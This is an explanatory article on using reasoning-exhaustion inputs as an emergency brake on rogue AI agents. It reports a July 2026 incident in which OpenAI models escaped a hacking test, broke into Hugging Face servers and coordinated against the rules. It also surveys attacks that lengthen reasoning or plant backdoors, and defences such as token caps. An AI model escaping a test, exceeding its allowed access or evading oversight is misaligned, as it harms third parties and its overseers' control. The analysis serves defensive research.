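# Could inputs that exhaust computation serve as an emergency brake on AI reasoning?

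## The proposal and what an emergency brake would have to do

A compute-exhaustion input is text, an image or other content that makes an AI system do much more computation than an ordinary input of the same kind. Security researchers have mostly studied such inputs as attacks on AI services. For example, someone sends a short puzzle, the model generates tens of thousands of words of reasoning about it, and the company running the model pays for the hardware and electricity. More recently, some defenders have planted similar material where hostile AI programs will come across it. An emergency brake would extend this defensive use: people would keep such an input ready and use it deliberately to halt an AI system that is doing harm.

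An intrusion in July 2026 is a concrete example of where such a brake might be used. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions over a weekend, launched from many short-lived sandboxes (walled-off computing environments). The company did not know whose model it was facing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later identified the models as OpenAI's own. They had escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and searched for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's machines. The incident may not be isolated. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

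Suppose an engineer at Hugging Face had noticed the intruding AI on the Saturday and planted a file that looked worth opening but contained a puzzle the AI could never finish. The AI opens the file, starts to reason, and spends the weekend on the puzzle instead of the servers.

The proposal is attractive because it takes no cooperation from the model's owner. The engineer had no access to the computers running the model and did not know whom to call. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, and stopped running the research model mainly responsible on July 25. The engineer did, however, control some of the text the intruder would read.

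Something close to this already exists. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, describes ways to catch hostile AI programs in loops, and Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports trials of several more traps by a company that sells decoys. Both aim to protect a network, which is a smaller job than halting the AI system that is attacking it. (Fiction got there long before. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* the crew tie up a computer possessed by a murderer by ordering it to compute pi to the last decimal place. The murderer leaves the computer and takes over a human body.)

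### How a reasoning model spends computation

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, making a pass through its network to produce each token and adding it to the text. The number of passes isn't fixed beforehand. Writing ends when the model produces a special end-of-sequence signal or when outside software cuts it off. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) list this open-ended process among the weaknesses an attacker can exploit, since anyone who can steer the model's output can also steer the amount of work it does.

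Reasoning models give that grip more leverage. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of intermediate steps, the reasoning trace, which the user often never sees. The length of the trace depends on what the model makes of the problem, so two questions of equal length can lead to traces of very different lengths. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a single request like this:

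C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

Here C is the amount of resources used by whoever runs the model. L_in is the number of tokens in the input, L_reasoning the number in the reasoning trace, and L_out the number in the final answer. κ (kappa) is the average amount of resources needed to process one token, combining computation, memory and energy.

Suppose κ is a thousandth of a cent per token, or $10 per million tokens. An ordinary request with 500 tokens of input, 1,500 of reasoning and 500 of answer uses 2,500 tokens and costs 2.5 cents. A puzzle with the same input and answer lengths that triggers 49,000 tokens of reasoning uses 50,000 tokens and costs 50 cents. The puzzle costs twenty times as much as the ordinary request, so its amplification factor is 20.

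For a brake, time matters more than money. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the ordinary request takes 20 seconds and the puzzle takes a little over eight minutes. That is a long wait for a chatbot's user but a small part of an intrusion that runs over a weekend. Keeping a single copy of the model occupied for 48 hours would take about 350 such puzzles in a row.

The formula is a simplification that underestimates the computation needed for long traces. Each new token draws on all the text before it, so later tokens take more computation than earlier ones. Liu and colleagues give a fuller expression in which one term grows with the square of the number of tokens written, so doubling the trace quadruples that term.

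Amplification factors depend on the choice of comparison. An input that takes twenty times as much computation as a greeting is much less impressive than one that takes twenty times as much as a hard mathematics problem. Gu and colleagues therefore divide by the median for ordinary inputs, matched to the unusual one by model, hardware, settings and type of task. They also warn that a very large factor may only reflect a tiny baseline.

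### Agents, and the software around them

The intruder at Hugging Face was an agent, a model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. Ordinary software called the harness feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools, and sets limits on time and spending. In a typical step, the harness sends the model its task and a record of what has happened so far. The model reasons and writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the record for the next step.

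An agent's bill is therefore the total for all its calls to the model. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) count input and output tokens across every call and name three ways the total can grow: material that stays in the model's context from one call to the next, tools that return very large outputs, and errors that make the agent repeat its loop. For example, a 10,000-token file that stays in the context for 50 calls adds 500,000 input tokens, even if the model never reasons about it at length.

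The harness also matters to the proposal because a puzzle that occupies the model does not occupy the harness. While the model deliberates, the harness still tracks the time and can drop that attempt and start another. It may also have been running several attempts from the start, since Tracebit concedes that attackers' harnesses can run them in parallel. Harnesses affect models' behavior as well as cost. When OpenAI repeated its hacking evaluation with the harness and standing instructions from its commercial product, the models' propensity to compromise outside infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100, though the result does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. An emergency brake would therefore have to stop the model, its harness and every copy the harness has started, whereas the cost formula describes one request to one copy.

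### Late answers and wrong answers

Security engineers distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system give a wrong answer, from attacks on availability, which delay the answer or prevent it. Compute-exhaustion inputs are attacks on availability. Gu and colleagues stress that these inputs may leave the answer unchanged, often by design, so that an operator who checks only for accuracy notices nothing wrong.

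An input that changes only an agent's timing may suit an attacker, but it is a problem for someone who wants a brake. The agent finishes its long deliberation with its skills and aims intact, and its next command is as harmful as it would have been eight minutes earlier. The value of the delay depends on the setting. The same survey gives the example of a self-driving car, where seeing a pedestrian one second late may amount to not seeing them at all. For an intruder with a whole weekend available, a delay of minutes matters mainly if a defender uses those minutes.

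### Alarm, brake or stop

In everyday speech, "emergency brake" covers at least three jobs, which the proposal tends not to distinguish. A tripwire raises an alarm when a system does something specified, without necessarily slowing or stopping it. A brake slows a system that keeps running. A stop ends the system's activity until someone restarts it. The engineer at Hugging Face could have used any of them. An alarm would have signaled that something was wrong, a brake would have given the engineer more time to revoke passwords, and a stop would have ended the incident.

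The puzzle adds little as an alarm for the person who plants it. A surge in computation shows up on the bill of whoever runs the model, which in July was OpenAI. Hugging Face would have seen only that something had opened a file. A canary, which is a decoy such as a fake password that alerts defenders when anyone touches it, gives the same warning without a puzzle. Tracebit's own product uses canaries to reveal the intruder and traps to delay it.

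Inputs that exhaust computation could more plausibly slow a model than stop it, and the size of the delay would have to be measured. A model in the middle of a 49,000-token trace is still computing at full speed. It stops only when it produces its end signal or when something outside it intervenes, and in the second case the outside mechanism stops the model, not the input. AI companies are building such mechanisms, though Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) found layers of partial defences and no single red button.

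The idea of building automatic safeguards into AI systems is older than reasoning models. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) used "tripwire" for a device that monitors a running AI and shuts it down when it detects an anomaly. They distinguished semantic tripwires, which monitor the content of the AI's thoughts or plans, from technical ones, which monitor only how the program executes. A jump in token use would trigger a technical tripwire. They expected an advanced AI to try to evade or remove its tripwires, and wanted a container with internal barriers to keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they were. A computation trap has no such barrier and acts only through the model's own processing of what it reads.

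### What the device would have to do

Emergency stops on factory machinery offer a standard to start from. A European Commission sheet describes devices that stop a machine's hazardous functions as quickly as possible "without creating any further risks", and refers to switches with mechanical latching, which hold their position after someone has pressed them. The European Union's AI Act applies part of this standard to software. Under *Article 14*, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Together with what the containment guidelines say about intelligent adversaries, these documents suggest six tests for a compute-exhaustion input.

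The input must reach the system. Unlike a button wired to its machine, a planted file works only if an agent opens it, and an agent sees only what its harness passes on. In July the actions came from many sandboxes, so a file placed where one agent would find it might not have reached the others.

An emergency brake must also work the first time. Babcock and colleagues note that many of the scenarios people worry about allow no second chance, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. This requirement is harder to meet when the brake has to stop many agents. If a trap has a 90% chance of catching each agent, and twenty agents meet it independently, the chance that it catches all twenty is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

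The effect must then last until people choose to release it, as it does with a latching factory switch. How long a computation trap lasts depends on the model's end signal and the limits in the harness, neither of which is controlled by the person who set the trap.

An emergency brake would also have to leave the agent's work in a safe state. An agent may be halfway through a change to a database when the delay begins, and a puzzle cannot finish the change or undo it. More troublingly, the puzzle might make the agent behave worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the July incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised against the rules, and agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part. This is a correlation, and OpenAI had trained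 the models to persist and was running them with reduced safeguards. A decoy file also may not occupy an agent as its assigned task does. Still, the trap is meant to create the same conditions, an unsolvable problem and a great deal of reasoning.

An emergency brake must not harm bystanders. Many customers' requests usually share the same hardware, so a request that uses a lot of computation delays the others. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, where no response could exceed about 32,000 tokens, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the service to everyone else. A trap for an agent that runs on a commercial service could similarly degrade service for people who have nothing to do with the emergency.

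Finally, the brake must keep working after the target model learns about it. Unlike a factory's stop button, a puzzle that depends on surprise may fail this requirement. Tracebit, which makes such puzzles, expects this to be a problem. It predicts that its research will end up in the training data of new models, and it has already found more capable models harder to deceive.

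## How inputs lengthen a model's reasoning

An input's usefulness as a brake depends on how long it delays the model, and researchers began measuring such delays before reasoning models existed. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. They searched for the inputs that needed the most and named them sponge examples because they soak up energy.

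Language models were easy targets, partly because of how software splits text into tokens. Unfamiliar text breaks into more pieces, so one rare 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with a typo. Output length matters more, and a strange enough input can make a translation model write a great many tokens. In many of the tests, sponge examples raised both energy use and running time about thirtyfold. The largest increase was on Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

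The same search raised energy use by only 1–3% on image classifiers. These networks resize every picture to fixed dimensions and pass it once through the same layers. Some chips save energy by skipping zeros in the calculation, so an unusual picture can raise energy use only by leaving fewer zeros to skip. An input is therefore dangerous when it can change how many steps the system takes.

The number of tokens a chatbot generates depends mostly on when the model produces its end-of-sequence signal, so several research groups tried to suppress that signal. One method, Engorgio, searches for strings of text that make an open model less likely to end its response. It needs access to the model's internals, and its strings worked poorly on other models. When Liu and colleagues sent them to ten newer models as plain queries, the responses averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the string's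 length. The same models used 1,158 tokens on short factual questions.

### Puzzles hidden in web pages

It is easier to make a reasoning model run longer by giving it a problem that takes a long time to work out than by tampering with the end signal.

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in the kind of material that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. Suppose a user asks about missions to Mars and the chatbot fetches an encyclopedia article. Someone has added a decoy problem to the article, along with text presenting it as something to solve first. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning trace before answering the question about Mars, so the user gets a normal answer, but later than usual.

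The largest reported increase is 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are in a short passage. o1 used about 160 reasoning tokens per question without the decoy and about 7,440 with it. On a set of murder mysteries, which take more thought, it went from 1,300 tokens to 7,710, a factor of only 6. Across all five groups of questions, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens with the decoy. The decoy added roughly the same number of tokens in each group, so the factor was smaller for questions that already took more reasoning.

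The amplification factor is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a brake. A factor as high as 46 can result from easy ordinary work rather than a long delay. The delay depends on how many tokens the puzzle adds, and at 100 tokens a second, 7,000 tokens take a little over a minute. A live test on ChatGPT fits that estimate. A question about Mars took 11 seconds with a clean document and 93 seconds with a doctored one.

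The models mostly still answered correctly. o1 answered every SQuAD question correctly with or without the decoy, and GPT-5 fell from 100% to 99%. On harder questions, accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others. Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, while o1 rose from 56% to 64% on problems about assigning people to teams. These two groups and a third had only 150 questions in total, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

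### Why Sudoku takes longer than olympiad mathematics

Before choosing their decoys, Kumar and colleagues gave six kinds of problem to three reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) and counted the reasoning tokens. The models averaged 21,080 tokens on Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which most professional mathematicians can't solve under exam conditions. They averaged 1,464 on questions about quantum physics.

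Their explanation is that a reasoning model keeps going as long as it can check its own steps. In a Sudoku, every entry either fits the rules or breaks them, so the model can repeatedly try a number, find a conflict, and go back to try another. In an olympiad problem, the model may be unable to tell whether a step has brought it closer to a proof, so it has less reason to backtrack and settles on an answer sooner.

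The token counts alone are not enough to distinguish this hypothesis from simpler ones, such as that a Sudoku takes many steps to write down. The gap also differs a lot between models. o1 used more than three times as many tokens on Sudoku as on the olympiad problems, but DeepSeek-R1 used only about 1.4 times as many.

If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for the engineer at Hugging Face, who wanted a puzzle that the intruder could never finish. The best decoys in this experiment were long tasks made of small steps on which a model makes steady progress, and such tasks eventually end.

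There is some evidence on the other side. *Inducing Overthink* (2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the observation that reasoning models ramble when a problem is incomplete or contradicts itself. An automated search altered the logical structure of ordinary problems and kept the versions that produced the longest responses. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the output of one of the four reasoning models grew by a factor of up to 26.1. Problems that the search had developed on a small model also worked on large commercial ones. A contradictory problem has no correct answer for a model to confirm, so checkable answers cannot be necessary for a long trace. (Checkable steps might still be. A model can verify each line of an argument that leads nowhere.)

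### Training a model to write the puzzles

ReasoningBomb automates the search further. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, to train a model to write puzzles. Its puzzles scored high if they were short, varied and likely to cause long reasoning. Running the target model on every puzzle would have been slow, since a weak puzzle took 23 seconds on their server and a strong one took 191. They instead used a small predictor to estimate how long the target's reasoning would be without running the target.

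The puzzles were tested on ten models, seven open and three commercial. The most effective version drew an average of 18,759 tokens per response, counting reasoning and answer together. That is 6 to 7 times the figure for "benign queries", which averages two sets, short factual questions (1,158 tokens) and everyday reasoning questions (4,268 tokens). Problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, are also benign, and the puzzles drew 1.57 times as many tokens as the 11,926 those problems drew.

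Even without the special training, a language model wrote puzzles that drew 13,904 tokens on average, about three quarters as many as with it.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger number, 286.7, which is the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt for a version of the attack whose prompts averaged only 60 tokens. This ratio does not compare the response with an ordinary one, so it is not an amplification factor in the sense used here. Ordinary AIME problems, which were not written to exhaust computation, score 96.6 on the same measure. The ratio also falls when the prompt gets longer, even if the response stays the same length. ReasoningBomb's longest prompts averaged 375 tokens and drew slightly more output than its shortest (17,570 tokens against 17,096), yet their ratio is 46.8. An attacker who sends thousands of queries has reason to care about short prompts, but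 a defender who leaves one file on a server does not.

The averages combine very different results from different models. With the most effective version, MiniMax-M2 produced 30,924 tokens, while Kimi-K2, which does not write a separate reasoning trace, produced 2,688. Another version raised Nemotron-3's average to 32,530, close to the experiment's output limit. Nobody knows how much longer the responses that hit the limit would have continued.

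The commercial models were Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the newest that any of these studies tested, though their makers have since released successors. They averaged 24,701, 6,783 and 21,646 tokens respectively on ReasoningBomb's puzzles, between 1.9 and 3.1 times what they used on AIME problems, so these newer models were still susceptible. GPT-5 used far fewer tokens on the puzzles than the other two, but it also used far fewer on AIME.

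### Coded questions and planted triggers

Decoys may fail if a model detects that they are irrelevant. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *ExtendAttack* that OpenAI's o3 often detected this with OverThink's decoy. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, the decoy increased o3's output from 769 tokens to 951, and the smaller o3-mini's from 839 to 9,200.

ExtendAttack replaces some of a question's characters with coded numbers. The model has to decode them to read the question, so it cannot skip the extra work as irrelevant. This raised o3's output on HumanEval to 2,153 tokens, 2.8 times the normal length, and o3 solved as many tasks as before. On AIME problems, where o3 already wrote more than 8,000 tokens, the increase was about 40%. Making the work hard to ignore greatly limits how much length the method can add.

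Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadThink*, changed the model itself by planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. They mixed altered examples into the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In those examples, the question contained the phrase, and a long, empty preamble came before the normal reasoning and the correct answer. The resulting models behaved normally until the phrase appeared. When it did, their reasoning on a set of mathematics problems grew more than 17-fold, with little change in accuracy.

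A backdoor removes the need to find a clever puzzle, but only someone who can tamper with the model's training can plant one. Hugging Face had no chance to do that with the models that broke into its servers.

The table sets some of these results beside the ordinary inputs that the researchers chose for comparison.

| Source | Model and ordinary input | Ordinary tokens | Tokens with the attack | Factor |
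|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Kumar and colleagues | o1, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten models, short factual questions | 1,158 | 18,759 | 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten models, AIME problems | 11,926 | 18,759 | 1.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | o3, small programming tasks | 769 | 2,153 | 2.8 |
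| Zhu and colleagues | o3, AIME problems | 8,571 | 11,798 | 1.4 |

*The rows from Kumar and colleagues count reasoning tokens only; the others count the whole response.*

The AIME rows are probably a better guide than the easy ones to an agent in the middle of a difficult intrusion. Such an agent may already use thousands of tokens on a single step, so a puzzle that adds 10,000 more would be a modest interruption. At 100 tokens a second, an average ReasoningBomb response lasts about three minutes, so keeping one copy of a model busy for a 48-hour weekend would take roughly 920 responses in a row.

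These inputs use the most computation of any found so far, but others that use more may exist. Gu and colleagues note that most studies in the field show that an input uses a lot of computation without establishing the maximum. Better searches could find longer traces, but that wouldn't settle whether they could find one that never ends.

### Long is not endless

Suppose each token a model writes has the same probability p of being the last. The average response is then 1/p tokens long. If p is 1/3,000, the average response has 3,000 tokens and takes 30 seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second.

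If an input makes the end signal ten times less likely, p falls to 1/30,000 and the average length rises to 30,000 tokens, which takes five minutes. Cutting p by another factor of 1,000 raises the average to 30 million tokens, or about 83 hours. The response still ends eventually unless p is exactly 0.

The average delay is also a poor guide to a safety device's reliability, because some responses end much earlier. If a response has probability p of ending at each token, the chance that it is still running after n tokens is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1/30,000, the average delay is five minutes, but nearly one response in ten ends within the first 30 seconds (3,000 tokens). For a 95% chance of keeping a single copy of the model occupied for 48 hours, p would have to be below about 1 in 340 million.

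In real models p, the chance of ending at each step, is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher once the model has stated an answer. If p shrinks fast enough as the text grows, the total probability of ever ending can stay below 1, so the response might never end. The most obvious way for this to happen is repetition, because a model that writes the same paragraph over and over never reaches the point where ending is likely.

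### Why reasoning models loop

Models get stuck this way even without an attacker. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave AIME problems to several open reasoning models and counted a response as looping if it contained the same stretch of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

Whether a model looped depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. An end signal with a probability of 10% will then never appear if some other token is always more likely, so p is zero in practice. Every model in the study looped at low temperatures. At temperature zero, the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which are trained to imitate the output of a stronger model, looped in 76% of its responses, and a much larger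 one looped in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which is why most providers recommend them.

Looping was more common on harder problems. One small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for any model, however large, there may be problems hard enough to make it loop. This is probably the most encouraging claim in the literature for building a computation trap, but nobody has shown it to be true.

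One explanation for loops in a model's reasoning is errors in what the model has learned. Suppose that in the training text, the next step is the right one 70% of the time and a restatement of something already known 30% of the time. The right step depends on the problem, and a weak model may be unable to tell it from nine other plausible steps. The model then spreads the 70% over ten candidates, giving each 7%, while the restatement is easy to recognize and keeps its full 30%. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable option, so it restates the known fact. This leaves it in much the same position as before, and it restates the fact again. Once the text has begun to repeat, the repetition makes further repetition more likely.

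Whether a model gets stuck in a loop depends on the model as well as the problem. In one case, the researchers took a small model's text from just before its final loop and gave it to the larger model that had served as its teacher. The teacher continued from there at temperature zero, did not get stuck, and made substantial progress.

To find tasks that cause loops, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems of seven kinds in *Circular Reasoning*, including long arithmetic, logical paradoxes and puzzles that require tracking many moves. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) looped on 62% of them. With their reasoning modes on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. Neither looped on two other difficult question sets, one of them AIME.

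Measurements inside two of the open models showed how firmly a model can get stuck in a loop. Once the loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero, and its internal state became nearly identical from one repetition to the next. Before that, the model had often restated the same idea in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait".

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict the earlier study. In their data, the looping rate fell with size among the distilled Qwen models, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion, but stayed near 30% at every size among the Qwen3 models. The two studies may be partly compatible, because larger models may loop less within some families while differences in training matter more between families.

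For a brake, the gap between 62% and 5% matters more than the dispute over size. The more capable models had the low rates, and a brake that works on one attempt in twenty is too unreliable for an emergency. Most of the loops in those models were numerical, with the same digits recurring in a long calculation. Only 0.3% of their responses contained the repeated statements that a stalled argument produces.

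### Loops made on purpose

Attackers have tried to cause loops deliberately, with the best results on small models. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered photographs too slightly to disturb a human viewer and asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to describe them. The altered images made the end signal less likely and pushed the model's internal state toward repetition. A model with 3 billion parameters normally wrote captions of about 67 tokens. With the altered images, its captions reached the output limit or came within a few tokens of it, at limits of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. When the researchers relaxed the limits, outputs were up to 367 times the normal length.

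Of the published attacks, this one comes closest to p = 0, but the conditions favored it. Fu and colleagues had full access to the models' parameters when they made the images, and they ran the models at temperature zero in the main tests. The models were captioning images, not reasoning. Even so, two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, often stopped on their own, averaging about 800 and 550 tokens under a limit of 1,024.

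Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) described their results in *ThinkTrap* as "infinite thinking". Their method, which needs no access to a model's internals, tries short prompts, measures the length of the responses and gradually improves the prompts. Finding a prompt that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about 10 cents. But the experiments cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, and a response that reaches that limit could be endless or about to finish. In the simple model above, with p at 1/30,000, about 87% of responses would reach 4,096 tokens, and all of them would eventually end.

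Li and colleagues also found that responses grew longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what the work on loops would suggest. They suggest that randomness weakens the end signal, which is normally very likely once a response is complete. Raising the temperature may therefore stop a model from repeating itself but also make it wander, so neither a high nor a low temperature reliably ends a model's reasoning or keeps it going.

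Poisoned training data can also make a model write without ending. *BadThink* describes an earlier family of attacks that do this and contrasts them with its own method, which keeps the final answer intact. Because researchers have to stop the model at some point, they can only infer that its output would be endless.

### What attackers want and what a brake needs

Most research on slowing reasoning models has tried to delay the answer while keeping it correct, which is the outcome least suited to an emergency brake. Kumar and colleagues included a correct answer to the user's question in their objective, and Zhu and colleagues treated any loss of accuracy as a failure of stealth.

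Attackers have also avoided loops in order to stay undetected. Simple monitoring software can recognize mechanical repetition, so Liu and colleagues wanted traces that look like honest work on a hard problem. Their method therefore searches for long, purposeful reasoning, which usually reaches a conclusion. Someone designing a brake would instead accept an obvious loop if it lasted. Apart from the work on captions and poisoned training data, little research has tried to produce such loops.

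One accidental result is closer to what a brake would need, because some models failed most of their tasks instead of only taking longer. Zhu and colleagues tried OverThink's decoy on a set of realistic programming tasks. The share solved by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 63% to 15%, and Qwen3-32B's share fell from 65% to 22%. The delay was unremarkable, since QwQ's responses grew only from about 4,500 tokens to 12,800.

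An attacker would call this a failure, but a defender might prefer it to a long delay. It still falls far short of stopping the model, because a model that fails a programming test may still be harmful, and an agent can try again. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Given the same tasks and decoy, o3 wrote about 400 extra tokens and solved exactly as many tasks as before.

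## Limits on tokens, time and money

The operator of an AI system can end a runaway response without understanding the puzzle that caused it. Ordinary software outside the model counts tokens and stops the model at a set number, called a token cap. Caps are easy to add and security guidance recommends them, so anyone who plants a computation trap should expect the target system to have one.

Operators have other ways to keep reasoning short, and some are much weaker. Gu and colleagues rank them from the strongest guarantee to the weakest: enforced limits, statistical stopping rules, training that makes a model briefer, and instructions to be brief.

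### Four controls, from strongest to weakest

A cap stops a response even if the model would never end it. Some attackers try to keep a model from producing its end signal by flipping bits in its stored parameters. Gu and colleagues note that the response still stops at an external token limit.

Enforcement can also be gradual. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense for servers with many users. The software compares each request's running time, memory use and length with those of ordinary requests, and lowers a user's reputation score when the requests look like attacks. Users with low scores wait longer and get a lower threshold for response length, which ranges from twice the average length to the system's maximum. If the average is 500 tokens and the maximum is 8,000, a user with half the starting score gets a threshold of 1,000 + 0.5 × 7,000 = 4,500 tokens. Once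 a response passes the threshold, the software makes the end signal more likely, especially if the model repeats itself.

In tests on six open models, this raised the server's capacity for ordinary users during an attack by up to 500%. Zhang and colleagues call the personal threshold a "soft cap". A response can exceed it, so only the system-wide maximum is a firm limit.

A statistical stopping rule checks whether the reasoning is getting anywhere. In one version tested by Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, software pauses the model after each paragraph of its reasoning, makes it give a final answer, and measures its confidence in that answer. Reasoning ends if the confidence reaches an upper threshold, since the model has probably finished. It also ends if the confidence falls below a lower threshold, which rises as the model uses more tokens:

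λ(ω) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and B is the total budget. The threshold climbs from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it climbs, and s sets the fraction of the budget at which the climb is centered. Suppose B is 10,000 tokens, l is 0, u is 0.9, c is 0.001 and s is 0.5. To continue, the model then needs a confidence of about 4% at 2,000 tokens, 45% at 5,000 and 86% at 8,000. A model whose confidence stays at 30% would have to stop after about 4,300 tokens.

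The operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm finds thresholds that meet it on problems with known answers. The algorithm adds a safety margin because the sample is small. With 50 problems and a 95% guarantee, the margin is about 17 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 random splits of past AIME problems, using 50 problems each time to set the thresholds. The error rate on the remaining problems stayed below the target, but without the margin it exceeded the target in many runs.

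The guarantee assumes that new problems resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. Control weakened, particularly for the lower threshold, when the new problems needed longer reasoning. That is a serious weakness against compute-exhaustion inputs, which people choose because they cause long reasoning. But the lower threshold exists to abandon hopeless problems. When at least half the problems were beyond the model, the upper threshold alone let many attempts run to the full budget, and the lower one ended most of the hopeless attempts early. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions and left agents to future work.

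Training can also make a model reason more briefly. Gu and colleagues cite CoT-Valve, which finds a direction in which to adjust a model's parameters to lengthen or shorten its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it shortened the average reasoning from 741 tokens to 225 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. These were ordinary problems, and the method doesn't guarantee a maximum length on inputs designed to exhaust computation.

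The weakest control is an instruction to reason concisely. In another result that Gu and colleagues cite, such an instruction shortened responses by about 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But the model may not follow the instruction, and a malicious user may be able to remove it.

By the end of 2025, developers using reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could set a maximum number of output tokens, which the service enforced. They could also choose a level of effort or thinking, a weaker control that changed the usual length of the reasoning without capping it. Liu and colleagues report that providers frequently set caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

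### Catching bad inputs or limiting all inputs

An operator could instead try to detect and block compute-exhaustion inputs. Liu and colleagues tested this with an open model, Qwen3-32B, as the target. One filter measured how improbable the wording of each prompt was. Another used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. A third had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the response. A prompt counted as caught if any of the three flagged it.

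The combined filters caught all of Engorgio's strings, which are mostly gibberish, but only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's prompts. They also flagged 1.1% of genuine AIME problems, so they barely distinguished an attack from a mathematics competition. (The 1.1% is probably a single response. That year's AIME had 30 problems, and the researchers seem to have run each one three times.)

The same filters caught only 1.6% of the puzzles that an ordinary language model wrote without ReasoningBomb's special training, and 2.7% of those from a reasoning model, so that training does not seem to be what hid ReasoningBomb's prompts. A hard puzzle looks much the same whether the sender wants the answer or wants to waste computation. Reading the response helps only a little, because ReasoningBomb's prompts led to responses averaging nearly 20,000 tokens, and the third filter checked only the first tenth. Waiting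 to check more would let the model use more computation.

A token cap has no such error rate because it doesn't classify inputs. It ends any response that reaches the token limit, so an attacker cannot get past it by making a puzzle look innocent. The cap also cuts off legitimate requests that need more tokens, and the operator controls how many by choosing the limit. Gu and colleagues add that ReasoningBomb's results justify skepticism about these particular filters but do not prove that every future detector will fail.

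A cap also limits only what it counts. Gu and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where software compares thousands of candidate objects and discards the duplicates. Limiting how many objects it finally reports does not reduce the work of comparing them. A language model writes each token in one step, so a limit on output also limits the work of writing, but it does not limit the work of reading the large files that an agent may open.

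### The largest possible slowdown

A cap makes it easy to calculate the most that any puzzle can achieve:

largest slowdown = token cap / length of an ordinary answer

Suppose an ordinary answer takes 3,000 tokens and the cap is 32,000. The largest slowdown is then 32,000/3,000, or about 10.7 times. At 100 tokens a second, the ordinary answer takes 30 seconds and the longest possible one takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds, however good the puzzle is. If the ordinary task takes 12,000 tokens, the largest slowdown is only about 2.7 times.

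When an attack reaches the token limit, the amplification factor depends mostly on where the operator set that limit. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. An attack that made those models run to the limit would produce a large amplification factor, but most of it would disappear if the operators lowered the limit.

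The table shows the same calculation for several caps. The last two columns come from Liu and colleagues' server simulation, in which one request in ten was an attack and the rest were short factual questions.

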